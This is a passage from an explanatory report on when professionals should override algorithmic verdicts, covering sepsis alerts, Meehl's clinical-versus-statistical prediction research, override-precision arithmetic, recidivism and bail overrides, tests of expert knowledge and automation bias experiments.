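# Professional judgement and algorithmic verdicts in safety-critical review: medicine, aviation, forensic science and AI audit

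## What does it mean to contest an algorithm's verdict?

Hospitals, airlines, crime laboratories and government agencies rely on software that produces verdicts on individual cases, such as that a patient probably has sepsis, that two aircraft are about to collide, or that a DNA sample matches a suspect. A trained professional often looks at the same case and sometimes comes to a different conclusion. Contesting the software's verdict means challenging it in order to correct it, set it aside or change the rule behind it. The same problem now arises in testing AI systems, where many of the verdicts come from automated graders, which are test scripts or AI models that mark another AI system's work.

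Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* recounts a dispute in a Nevada emergency room that shows most of the difficulties of contesting an algorithm's verdict. Adam Hart, an experienced nurse, was helping in the department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's electronic system flagged sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse, who was directing the staff, told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined the woman and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not clearing fluid properly, and he warned that a large infusion could fill her lungs with fluid. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and repeated the instruction, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding volume.

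The story comes from Hart's side, and the hospital declined to comment. The story doesn't settle whether the woman had sepsis, and the flag may well have been correct. Hart was contesting the treatment that the protocol attached to the flag, not the flag itself, though the two are easy to confuse in a heated argument.

Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, makes a model that predicts sepsis. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the current version's inputs include the patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and medication. Every 15 minutes, the model uses them to calculate a score between 0 and 100. A score above a chosen threshold triggers an alert, and a hospital protocol tells staff how to respond. Someone contesting the verdict can object to the inputs, the way the model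 scores them, the threshold or the protocol.

### Terms

An algorithmic verdict is a conclusion (a score, class, alert, match or pass/fail mark) that a fixed rule or trained model produces about a particular case. A case is discordant when the expert and the algorithm reach different conclusions about it. An override is an authorised person's decision to replace the algorithm's verdict with a different one. Hart could refuse to give the fluids, but only a physician had the authority to order something else.

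Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that an algorithm can outperform physicians only by sometimes contradicting them, so disagreement does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong. It is more useful to ask who tends to be right when the two differ. One measure of this is override precision, the share of overrides in which the person was right and the algorithm wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 reader study, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, and their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499. They accepted the AI's recommendation in 395 of these and were then correct 96% of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were correct in 33, an override precision of about 32%. That is poor, but the clinicians were judging images in an experiment and, unlike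 Hart, had little chance to notice anything about a patient that the software had missed.

When a professional and an algorithm disagree, neither has to be right. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. After seeing the recommendation, the doctor might reasonably choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither had proposed.

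Two failings of judgement recur in this field. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice where one would accept the same advice from a person. Psychologists have measured both in experiments, but the labels are easy to misapply outside the laboratory. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* relays the case of Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, who was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong for a patient with leukaemia. She drew the patient's blood anyway because she believed hospital rules required it, and the test came back negative. This was not automation bias, though it looks similar, because she never believed the alert. Hart's refusal was hardly algorithm aversion either, since his reason came from the patient and he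 would presumably have refused the same fluids if a colleague had suggested them unprompted.

Institutions can also divide the work so that fewer disputes fall on one person. Under deferral, the algorithm decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. For example, laboratory software might release plainly normal results and send doubtful ones to a pathologist. (Philosophers use "deference" for the opposite, when a person yields to the machine.) Under arbitration, another reviewer or a panel settles a disagreement. The philosophers Kempt and Nagel have proposed that any conflict between a physician's diagnosis and an AI's should require a second physician. Pozzi and colleagues object that a patient with a lung clot may not be able to wait for one, and that the second physician may recommend yet another treatment. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* notes that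 cost is another drawback. Cardiologists surveyed for *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* most often said they would order further tests when the AI contradicted them.

### False alarms, missed cases and base rates

A yes-or-no verdict can be wrong in two ways. An alert can sound for a patient who does not have the condition (a false positive) or fail to sound for one who does (a false negative). Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the alert catches, and specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom no alert sounds. A nurse cannot work out from these figures alone how likely a particular alert is to be correct, because that also depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the patients the system monitors.

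Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of the encounters in the analysis involved sepsis. The researchers set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of those cases, and at that setting its specificity was 83%. For 1,000 encounters, the rates work out roughly like this:

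| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sepsis | 25 | 16 | 41 |
| No sepsis | 163 | 796 | 959 |
| Total | 188 | 812 | 1,000 |

Only 25 of the 188 alerts are correct, or 13%. The general formula is:

share of alerts that are correct = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If sepsis affected 20% of patients and the model's error rates stayed the same, 47% of alerts would be correct. Specificity matters just as much. At Emory Healthcare in Georgia, 3.5% of patients had sepsis, a lower rate than at Michigan, but specificity was 94% and a quarter of the alerts were correct.

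These numbers show that most alerts from a model like Michigan's end as Beebe's did, with a negative test, even when the software is working as designed. A nurse who dismissed every alert would be right 87% of the time, but would also dismiss 25 patients with sepsis. High override precision is therefore not enough to vindicate the person overriding, because the harm from mistaken overrides also has to be considered. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* states that each hour of delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% increase in mortality.

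An alert that raises the probability of sepsis from 4% to 13% is a good reason to examine a patient and perhaps draw blood, but a much weaker reason to give a dialysis patient a treatment that could fill her lungs with fluid.

The standard for a "correct" verdict also depends partly on what clinicians did. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, and the patient showed signs of organ dysfunction. The table therefore leaves out any sepsis that staff never recognised or treated. Deciding whether the expert or the algorithm was right requires checking how the correct answer was established.

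### Who has the last word

Institutions allocate authority between person and algorithm in four main ways.

1. The algorithm advises and the person decides. Example: a radiologist sees the software's mark on a scan and writes the report she thinks right.
2. The algorithm decides unless a person vetoes it. Example: a rollercoaster's safety system halts the ride, and staff can override the stop.
3. The person must follow the algorithm, apart from stated exceptions; the name for this here is machine priority. Example: an airliner's collision-avoidance system orders a climb, and the crew must climb.
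4. The algorithm decides and the affected person may appeal. Example: a lender's software refuses a loan, and the applicant asks for a review.

Official guidance in medicine strongly favours human control. Pozzi and colleagues cite the American Medical Association, the World Health Organization and the EU's AI Act as supporting a human's power to override an AI system's output. They criticise these texts for leaving users to work out when an override is appropriate. Overriding a system can be unwise. At the Alton Towers theme park in England, five people were seriously injured after a human overruled a rollercoaster's computerised safety system.

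Written policy can also differ from practice on the ward. Beebe said that she needed a physician's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she was wrong. UC Davis told the Wall Street Journal that its sepsis protocols are recommended, not required, and that nurses face no discipline for an override unless it is blatantly against standards of care. Beebe's account is close to machine priority, with a physician controlling the exception, rather than the advisory role the hospital described.

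She is not alone. National Nurses United, a US nurses' union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of that group, Becker's Hospital Review reports, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor. Because the union campaigns on this subject, its survey is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but it does suggest that many nurses do not think they have the authority that official guidance assumes.

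Most academic writing on "contestability" concerns the person affected by a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines it as giving someone subject to a decision information they can use to demand that it be revoked, and assumes for simplicity that no human made the final decision. Contestation in this sense happens after the decision. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) also includes third parties and the staff who operate a system, and counts audits and control over input data among the means of contesting. This broader view suits safety-critical work better, because Hart's objection was most useful before anyone had opened the drip.

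Without access to the record, people reviewing an appeal can do little more than look at the same score again. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that reviewers need guaranteed access to the record, including material about the model when their reasoning depends on it, and that the provider should have no discretion over whether they may hear a case.

### Three grounds, three remedies

Bayamlıoğlu (2018), in *On the possibility of normative contestation of automated data-driven decisions*, suggests treating an automated decision like a legal one, which applies rules to facts. The comparison helps separate three objections that people tend to confuse: the facts may be wrong, the rule may be sound in general but not fit the case, or the rule itself may be bad.

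When the input is wrong or missing, the remedy is to correct the data and run the algorithm again. Epic recommends disregarding its model's scores in the first hour of care if no complete blood count is available, because such scores vary too much. At Michigan this left 30% of sepsis cases without a reliable prediction before onset, a gap that a blood count would fill. People can object on these grounds without claiming better judgement than the algorithm, and a patient or clerk who spots a mistake in the record can do so as well as a specialist.

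Sometimes every entry in the record is accurate, but the rule leaves out the decisive fact. Ziad Obermeyer, a health-policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models lack information about how patients walk or answer questions. At a conference at Columbia University's Data Science Institute (2026), nursing informatics researcher Sarah Collins Rossetti said that records do not fully capture nurses' decisions. In what psychologists call a broken-leg case, an expert knows a rare, decisive fact that the algorithm does not take into account. Hart's patient comes close, at least as far as the protocol is concerned, because fluids may be right for most people with a sepsis flag but dangerous for a woman on dialysis. The remedy is an override, which changes the outcome for her and leaves the rule in place for everyone else. It requires someone on the spot with both the knowledge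 and the authority to act.

A rule that is wrong in general needs changing or withdrawing, and overriding it case by case is a poor substitute. The first version of Epic's sepsis model is an example. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations and was one of several independent evaluations that found it performed poorly. One suspected cause was that the model used antibiotics as a predictor, although doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis. A bedside nurse could not have fixed that by overriding the model. Epic released a redesigned version in 2022, and it did better than the original at all four health systems in the 2026 validation. But as of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

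Michigan's MiDAS system, which accused people of unemployment-benefit fraud, shows how little human review can achieve when the underlying process is bad. An essay in Psyche reports that officials working with MiDAS made false findings of fraud about 44% of the time, and that the system did far worse on its own.

The person objecting often cannot tell which ground applies. Beebe thought the algorithm was not accounting for her patient's leukaemia. The diagnosis may have been missing from the data, or the model may have had it and this patient was unusual. The model may also be wrong about leukaemia patients generally, in which case every nurse on an oncology ward would face the same false alarms. Each problem needs a different fix by a different person, but Beebe could not tell which one she faced because, as she put it, "I can't know why". An article from the University of Melbourne describes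 teachers in the same position, who were scored by a system without clearly understanding which factors it used.

A hospital that records the reason for each override can at least look for patterns afterwards. If it finds that an exception justified for one dialysis patient was needed for twenty, it has good reason to rewrite the protocol. An institution that treats each override as a separate act of defiance will never find that pattern.

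## When is an expert right to overrule a statistical rule?

Psychologists were arguing over this question long before hospitals used software to flag sepsis. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also treated patients, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book comparing two ways of forecasting how a person will behave or fare. Grove and Meehl (1996) describe a statistical (or mechanical) prediction as one that comes from an equation, a graph or an actuarial table, and a clinical prediction as an informal conclusion that someone reaches in their head. For the book, Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both methods, and in all but one the statistical method was at least as accurate as the clinician.

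Meehl allowed for exceptions to following the formula. The encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl* describes his best-known one, the broken-leg case. A formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula and predict that he will stay at home. The fact is easy to verify and nearly decisive, but too rare for anyone to have built it into the formula.

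Meehl thought that psychologists seldom have evidence as good as a broken leg. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed studies in which clinicians saw the statistical conclusion and could depart from it. The clinicians found too many exceptions. More of their departures were wrong than right, so their override precision, in this report's terms, was below 50%.

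### How large is the formula's advantage?

Researchers have rerun Meehl's comparison many times, and two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) cover most of that work. In a fair comparison, both methods must predict the same outcome for the same or similar people. Researchers must also test the formula on people whose records were not used to build it, since any formula looks good on the data that produced it. The expert should see at least the facts the formula uses.

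Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies from psychology and medicine and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties. In a 1996 preface, which *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes, Meehl wrote that clinicians did better in no more than 5% of the same 136 studies. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed 67 studies from a 56-year period, covering only predictions by mental health practitioners. In the most rigorous subset of these studies, statistical methods were 13% more accurate.

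The formula's advantage is consistent but not enormous, and in a large share of the studies the expert did about as well. An institution may still prefer the formula because it costs less to run. But an average over all cases does not show whether an expert who has seen the formula's answer should ever change it.

In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) explains Meehl's result. A statistical rule is very hard to beat when there are only a few possible outcomes, a machine can read the data, and people judge predictions by their average accuracy. Suppose 70% of parolees with a certain record stay out of trouble. A rule that predicts success for all of them is right 70% of the time. A parole officer who predicts failure for 30% of them, without knowing anything else relevant, is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The officer loses accuracy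 by treating people differently for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

People also apply their own rules less consistently than even a mediocre formula, which always gives the same result for the same inputs. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 22,361 bail decisions by magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In similar cases, magistrates matched their own earlier decisions 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time.

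### Did the experts get a fair chance?

Defenders of clinical judgement have objected that many of these studies denied the experts their usual information. A psychologist who normally interviews a patient for an hour may have had only test scores. This is a reasonable complaint about some of the studies, but the experts did not do well in others where they had more information than the formula. Sarbin (1943), whose study Grove and Meehl recount, asked college counsellors to predict students' grades. The counsellors had interviews, personality scores and detailed personal records, but they did no better than an equation that used only an aptitude test and the student's standing at high school. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, perhaps because people give a vivid conversation more weight than it deserves.

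A second objection is that researchers study outcomes that are easy to record, such as grades, diagnoses and new arrests. Much professional work can't be scored this way. A doctor may have to decide which of several treatments suits a frail patient who fears hospitals, and a formula for predicting death within 30 days doesn't answer that. Recht's conditions reflect this limit, since they confine Meehl's result to questions with a few possible answers and a way of scoring them. But many of the verdicts that professionals contest do answer such questions, such as whether a patient has sepsis or whether a defendant will turn up in court. Meehl's result applies when an expert disputes one of these answers, but it may not apply when the expert disputes what to do about it.

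The studies also compared experts with formulas fitted and tested for the purpose. Meehl's work does not guarantee that a commercial product will be any good. A nurse who doubted the first version of Epic's sepsis model, for example, was not going against Meehl's evidence.

### When intuition deserves trust

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) is a joint paper by Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors in judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied firefighters and other professionals who make good decisions under pressure. They wrote it to find out where they disagreed, and ended up agreeing on most points. They describe intuition as the recognition of patterns a person has met before. They argue that it deserves trust when the work contains cues that regularly go with particular outcomes and the person has had enough practice, with clear feedback, to learn them. Where the cues are weak,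 a formula usually does better because it can detect faint regularities and apply them the same way every time.

An expert's confidence is weak evidence of being right, because people also feel confident about patterns that don't exist. A job title doesn't settle the matter either, because, as Kahneman and Klein noted, a professional can have sound intuitions about some parts of a job and poor ones about others. A nurse who sees within the hour how a patient responds to fluids has a good chance to learn from it. A probation officer who predicts whether someone will commit a crime in the next two years has to wait a long time to find out, and may be handling other cases by then.

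### What an override gains or costs

An expert who is less accurate than an algorithm can still improve on it, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose that in 1,000 yes-or-no cases the algorithm is right on 900 and the expert on 850, and that their errors are independent, so the expert is equally likely to be wrong whether the algorithm is right or wrong.

| | Expert right | Expert wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
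| Algorithm right | 765 | 135 | 900 |
| Algorithm wrong | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The expert and the rule disagree on 220 cases (135 + 85), and the expert is right on 85 of those, or 39%. If the expert overrules the rule every time they disagree, the number of correct verdicts falls from 900 to 850. But suppose the expert overrules it only 60 times, when the evidence seems especially strong, and is right 45 times. Those 45 overrides each correct an error and the other 15 each create one, so the number of correct verdicts rises from 900 to 930.

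Let N be the number of overrides and p the override precision. The overrides correct Np errors and create N(1 − p) new ones, so

net gain in correct verdicts = Np − N(1 − p) = N(2p − 1)

The 60 selective overrides add 60 × (1.5 − 1) = 30 correct verdicts, while overriding in all 220 disagreements would lose 50. Overriding improves accuracy only when p is above one half, whatever the expert's overall record. The expert in the example is less accurate than the algorithm on average but still improves on its results by judging when to override it. Most of the skill is in that choice, which the deferral systems described in a later section are designed to automate.

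When there are more than two possible answers, an override may replace one error with another. N overrides then produce a net gain of N(p − q) correct answers, where p is the share in which the expert was right and q is the share in which the algorithm was right. In the ear-disease study described in the previous section, clinicians rejected the AI's diagnosis 104 times and were right on 33. If the AI was right on all the rest, the rejections led to a net loss of 38 correct diagnoses, and somewhat fewer if both were sometimes wrong.

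The assumption of independent errors is generous. An expert and an algorithm who work from the same faulty record will tend to make the same mistakes, and so will an expert who has learned from the same textbook cases as the algorithm. No override can correct an error that both of them make. Keep the accuracies at 900 and 850, and let the overlap grow:

| Algorithm's 100 errors that the expert shares | Disagreements | Disagreements where the expert is right | Most correct verdicts possible |
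|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 220 | 85 (39%) | 985 |
| 60 | 130 | 40 (31%) | 940 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 (0%) | 900 |

In the bottom row the expert adds nothing, despite being exactly as accurate as before. An institution that wants useful second opinions should therefore consider how the expert's errors differ from the algorithm's as well as how many there are. If it records only the two accuracy figures, it can't tell which row applies.

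So far every error has counted the same, which is rarely true in safety-critical work. Suppose the algorithm clears a case and the expert wants to flag it. With probability p the expert is right and the override prevents a miss. With probability 1 − p it causes a false alarm. The override pays on average when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

and rearranging gives

p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

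If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, an expert who changes a rule's verdict from "clear" to "flag" needs to be right only 10% of the time. An expert who changes "flag" to "clear" needs to be right 90% of the time, because a wrong override then causes a miss.

If missing one patient with sepsis does as much harm as nine false alarms, dismissing alerts is justified only when the nurse is right at least 90% of the time. A nurse who dismissed every sepsis alert at Michigan would have been right 87% of the time. She would have avoided 163 false alarms but missed 25 patients, which is as harmful as 225 false alarms. The ratio depends on what staff do after an alert, since a needless blood test is a much smaller burden than a needless infusion.

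### Overrides of recidivism scores

Criminal justice offers the largest body of field evidence, because probation services have used risk scores for decades and usually let officers adjust them. In *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*, a title that refers to Meehl's example, Guay and Parent (2018) studied 3,646 people in Canada whom assessors had scored with the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory, a widely used questionnaire. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, report that the assessors changed the risk level in 237 cases, lowering it in 144 and raising it in 93. Within that group, the adjusted levels predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. Upward and downward changes also gave different results, which a single figure for all overrides can hide.

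Cohen and colleagues' own study was much larger, covering 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States. Probation officers score each person on 15 items, and the total determines which of four risk levels the person is assigned. Officers changed the level for 10.6% of people, nearly always upward. The researchers measured predictive performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is roughly the chance that a tool ranks someone who is later arrested above someone who is not. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1.

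| Type of override | People | AUC of original levels | AUC of adjusted levels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Policy on sex offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The worst result came from a federal policy rather than from individual judgement. The policy allowed officers to move people with sex-offence convictions to a higher level regardless of their score, and about 93% of those they moved went to the highest level. When nearly everyone is in the same category, the category predicts almost nothing. Because one general rule was replacing another, we can learn little from this result about whether officers can recognise a broken leg.

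The discretionary overrides are a better test, and they also made prediction worse, though by less. The officers' reasons help explain why. The most common was substance abuse, at 25%, and Cohen and colleagues point out that the tool already covers some of the most frequent reasons. An officer who raises a score for drug use when the score already includes it counts the same fact twice, which is close to the opposite of a broken-leg case, where the expert knows something the rule leaves out.

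Caution alone doesn't seem to justify the officers' overrides. If missing a future offender is much worse than supervising someone too closely, officers could justify raising the risk level of many people who would never have offended. But even if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, at least 10% of the people raised would have to offend for the overrides to be justified. Officers used their discretion to move 6,851 people out of the lowest level, and 7.4% of them had a new arrest within two years. The comparison is loose, since a risk level is not a yes-or-no verdict and an arrest is not the same as a crime.

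Closer supervision may also have prevented some offences, which would make a correct override look like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall rate of new arrests was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. This doesn't answer the objection, because both figures describe the same people and would be equal whatever effect supervision had. Still, smaller studies also suggest that overrides make predictions worse. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* reports that assessors in Ontario changed 15.4% of scores, 94.1% of them upward, and that the adjusted levels were generally worse predictors.

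### Bail, and the outcome nobody sees

Bail decisions show much more clearly how hard it is to check an override. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial or hold him in jail, based mainly on whether he is likely to miss a court date or commit a new offence. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on past cases in New York City. According to Manchanda and colleagues' summary, such models could predict failure to appear better than judges did, while also reducing incarceration and racial disparities. In Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, the algorithm cut crime by up to 25% without changing the jailing rate, or cut the jailing rate by up to 42% without increasing crime.

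Those are simulations because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if the judge had let him go. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes get recorded. If a judge releases someone the algorithm would detain, the defendant's later conduct shows who was right, but there is no such evidence when a judge detains someone the algorithm would release. A count of a court's visible mistakes would therefore include only the lenient ones. Judges don't see their mistaken detentions either, so bail fails Kahneman and Klein's second condition, that experts need feedback to learn from.

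The problem is common outside courts. A hospital that tests only the patients its doctors suspect of having a disease doesn't learn for certain who else has it, and a bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid a loan.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by starting with lenient judges, who release most defendants and so leave many outcomes on record. The algorithm picked the riskiest of these released defendants to detain until its release rate matched that of a stricter judge. The researchers could then compare the defendants left free by the algorithm with those left free by the stricter judge. This works because courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, so the lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

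*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines what judges add to an algorithm's advice, using 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. For each case, the judge received a report with the defendant's risk scores and a recommendation. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

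A judge may override the algorithm simply because she is stricter or more lenient than the people who set its threshold. Such overrides reflect how she weighs the two kinds of error, not how well she predicts. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) would have followed if the algorithm had chosen which 80% to release.

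To estimate how the algorithm would have performed, the researchers needed to know how the defendants whom judges had jailed would have behaved if released. They took all the defendants with risk scores below a given cutoff and plotted, for each judge, the share released against the rate of misconduct among those released. They then drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The height of the line there estimates the misconduct rate if everyone in the group had been released. They repeated this at different cutoffs to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

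By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though that figure is uncertain (the standard error is 14 percentage points). On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Among the defendants they released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% for all defendants. If that estimate is right, the judges were on the whole jailing the safer defendants, and releasing everybody would have resulted in a lower rate of misconduct.

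The method depends on extending those lines correctly. Without that step, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, because anywhere from none to all of the jailed defendants might have committed misconduct if released. The results held up when the researchers drew the lines in other ways, counted only violent arrests, or weighted offences by their social cost. The results also assume that judges were trying to do what the law asked of them, which in this city was to prevent misconduct while releasing most people. A judge with some other aim would look unskilled by this measure even if she achieved it.

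About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm, with less misconduct among the defendants they released than the algorithm would have had at the same release rate. This was more than luck, since a judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second (the correlation was 0.64). These judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Neither years of experience nor a law degree distinguished them. The only background that did was police work, and former officers were less likely to be in the better group.

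The better judges seem to have differed from the weaker ones in how they used facts that the algorithm left out. In a survey, the better judges said they gave weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants just after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Most of the judges decided from the written report before speaking to the defendant, so even the better ones had little extra information.

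A court could not reliably use the study's estimates to let only the best tenth of judges override the algorithm. The judges had an average of about 600 cases each, and the researchers warn that the estimates are generally too imprecise to rate individual judges. A hospital department where each doctor overrides an alert a few times a month would have even less data. Encouraging everyone to comply more often would not obviously help either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but misconduct changed little.

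Unexplained decisions can have ordinary explanations, too. Manchanda and colleagues looked for rulings by Harris County magistrates that did not fit any simple formula based on the same magistrate's other decisions. These made up 2% to 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate. The researchers then read the hearing records for a sample of these rulings and traced every one to a data error, charges in another county or a detail of the case missing from the database. They did not check how the defendants behaved afterwards, so the magistrates may still have been wrong. But a reviewer who saw only the database would have thought these rulings arbitrary.

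### Testing whether experts know something extra

An institution could avoid some of this difficulty by asking only whether its experts have useful information that the algorithm lacks. Comparing accuracy won't answer that question, as *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) shows with a simple example. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two quantities and some random noise. The algorithm receives only the first quantity but uses it precisely. The expert sees both but notices only whether each is positive or negative. The expert can easily be less accurate than the algorithm and still know something about the second quantity that no algorithm could work out from the first.

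Their test looks for cases that are identical as far as the algorithm can tell. In statistical terms, it asks whether the expert's prediction and the true outcome are independent once one knows the algorithm's inputs. The procedure is short:

1. Pair up cases with the same inputs, or inputs as close as possible.
2. Count the errors the experts made across all the pairs.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the experts' two decisions, and count the errors again.
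4. Repeat the third step many times, and see how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

If the experts know nothing beyond the algorithm's inputs, swapping their decisions between paired people who look the same to the algorithm will often give results just as good. If the real decisions almost always do better than the swapped ones, the experts were able to tell those people apart.

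Alur and colleagues applied this to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, which doctors use for this decision, adds up points for eight items such as blood pressure and haemoglobin, with an adjustment for sex. It leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding much worse. The researchers counted admission as the right decision if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or was sent home but had to come back within 30 days.

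| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Serious cases admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score is more accurate overall than the doctors, but the bottom row shows that this means little when one kind of error does more harm than the other. A hospital that admitted only patients scoring above 7 would be right far more often, but it would send home more than a quarter of the serious cases. A threshold of 1 is a credible alternative to the doctors' judgement, because it avoids many needless admissions and misses only slightly more serious cases.

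The test compared 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have changed the number of errors in 44 pairs, increasing it in 42 and reducing it in two. By chance, that is about as likely as getting 42 heads in 44 coin tosses. The doctors were using information that the nine inputs did not contain, and no algorithm limited to those inputs could have replaced it.

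The result shows that the doctors had extra knowledge, but swapping made no difference in 956 of the 1,000 pairs, so that knowledge affected a small share of decisions. A model with access to the patient's medication list might capture part of it. Alur and colleagues also warn that their method assumes the expert's decision does not change the outcome, which may not hold in a hospital. If admission makes a patient more likely to receive an urgent procedure, admitted patients will look more seriously ill than the matched patients who went home, and the doctors will look better informed than they were. In the study, a specialist usually decided on the procedure after the emergency doctor had admitted the patient, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

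Later work tries to use experts' extra knowledge. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, group the cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart and use human judgement only for the groups where it helps. They found that people could improve predictions in particular groups even where the algorithm was better on average, and that those groups could be identified in advance. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) extends the approach to decisions meant to change the outcome, using a trial of college advising in which advisers learned about students' struggles through regular meetings. Advisers in that setting need to identify which students would benefit from help, not just foresee who will drop out. The paper's statistical test checks a necessary condition for this kind of expertise, but passing it does not prove that advisers have it.

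## How do experts behave when an algorithm disagrees with them?

An expert who has information the algorithm lacks still has to act on it at the right moment. Automation bias and algorithm aversion can both make this harder, and psychologists have studied them in experiments since the 1990s.

### Following a machine that is wrong

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty students each completed eight short flights. They had to keep a marker on a moving target, watch four gauges, and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could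 make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Psychologists call these misses omission errors, and they call following a wrong instruction a commission error. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have caught the mistakes by checking the instruments, and only one student followed none.

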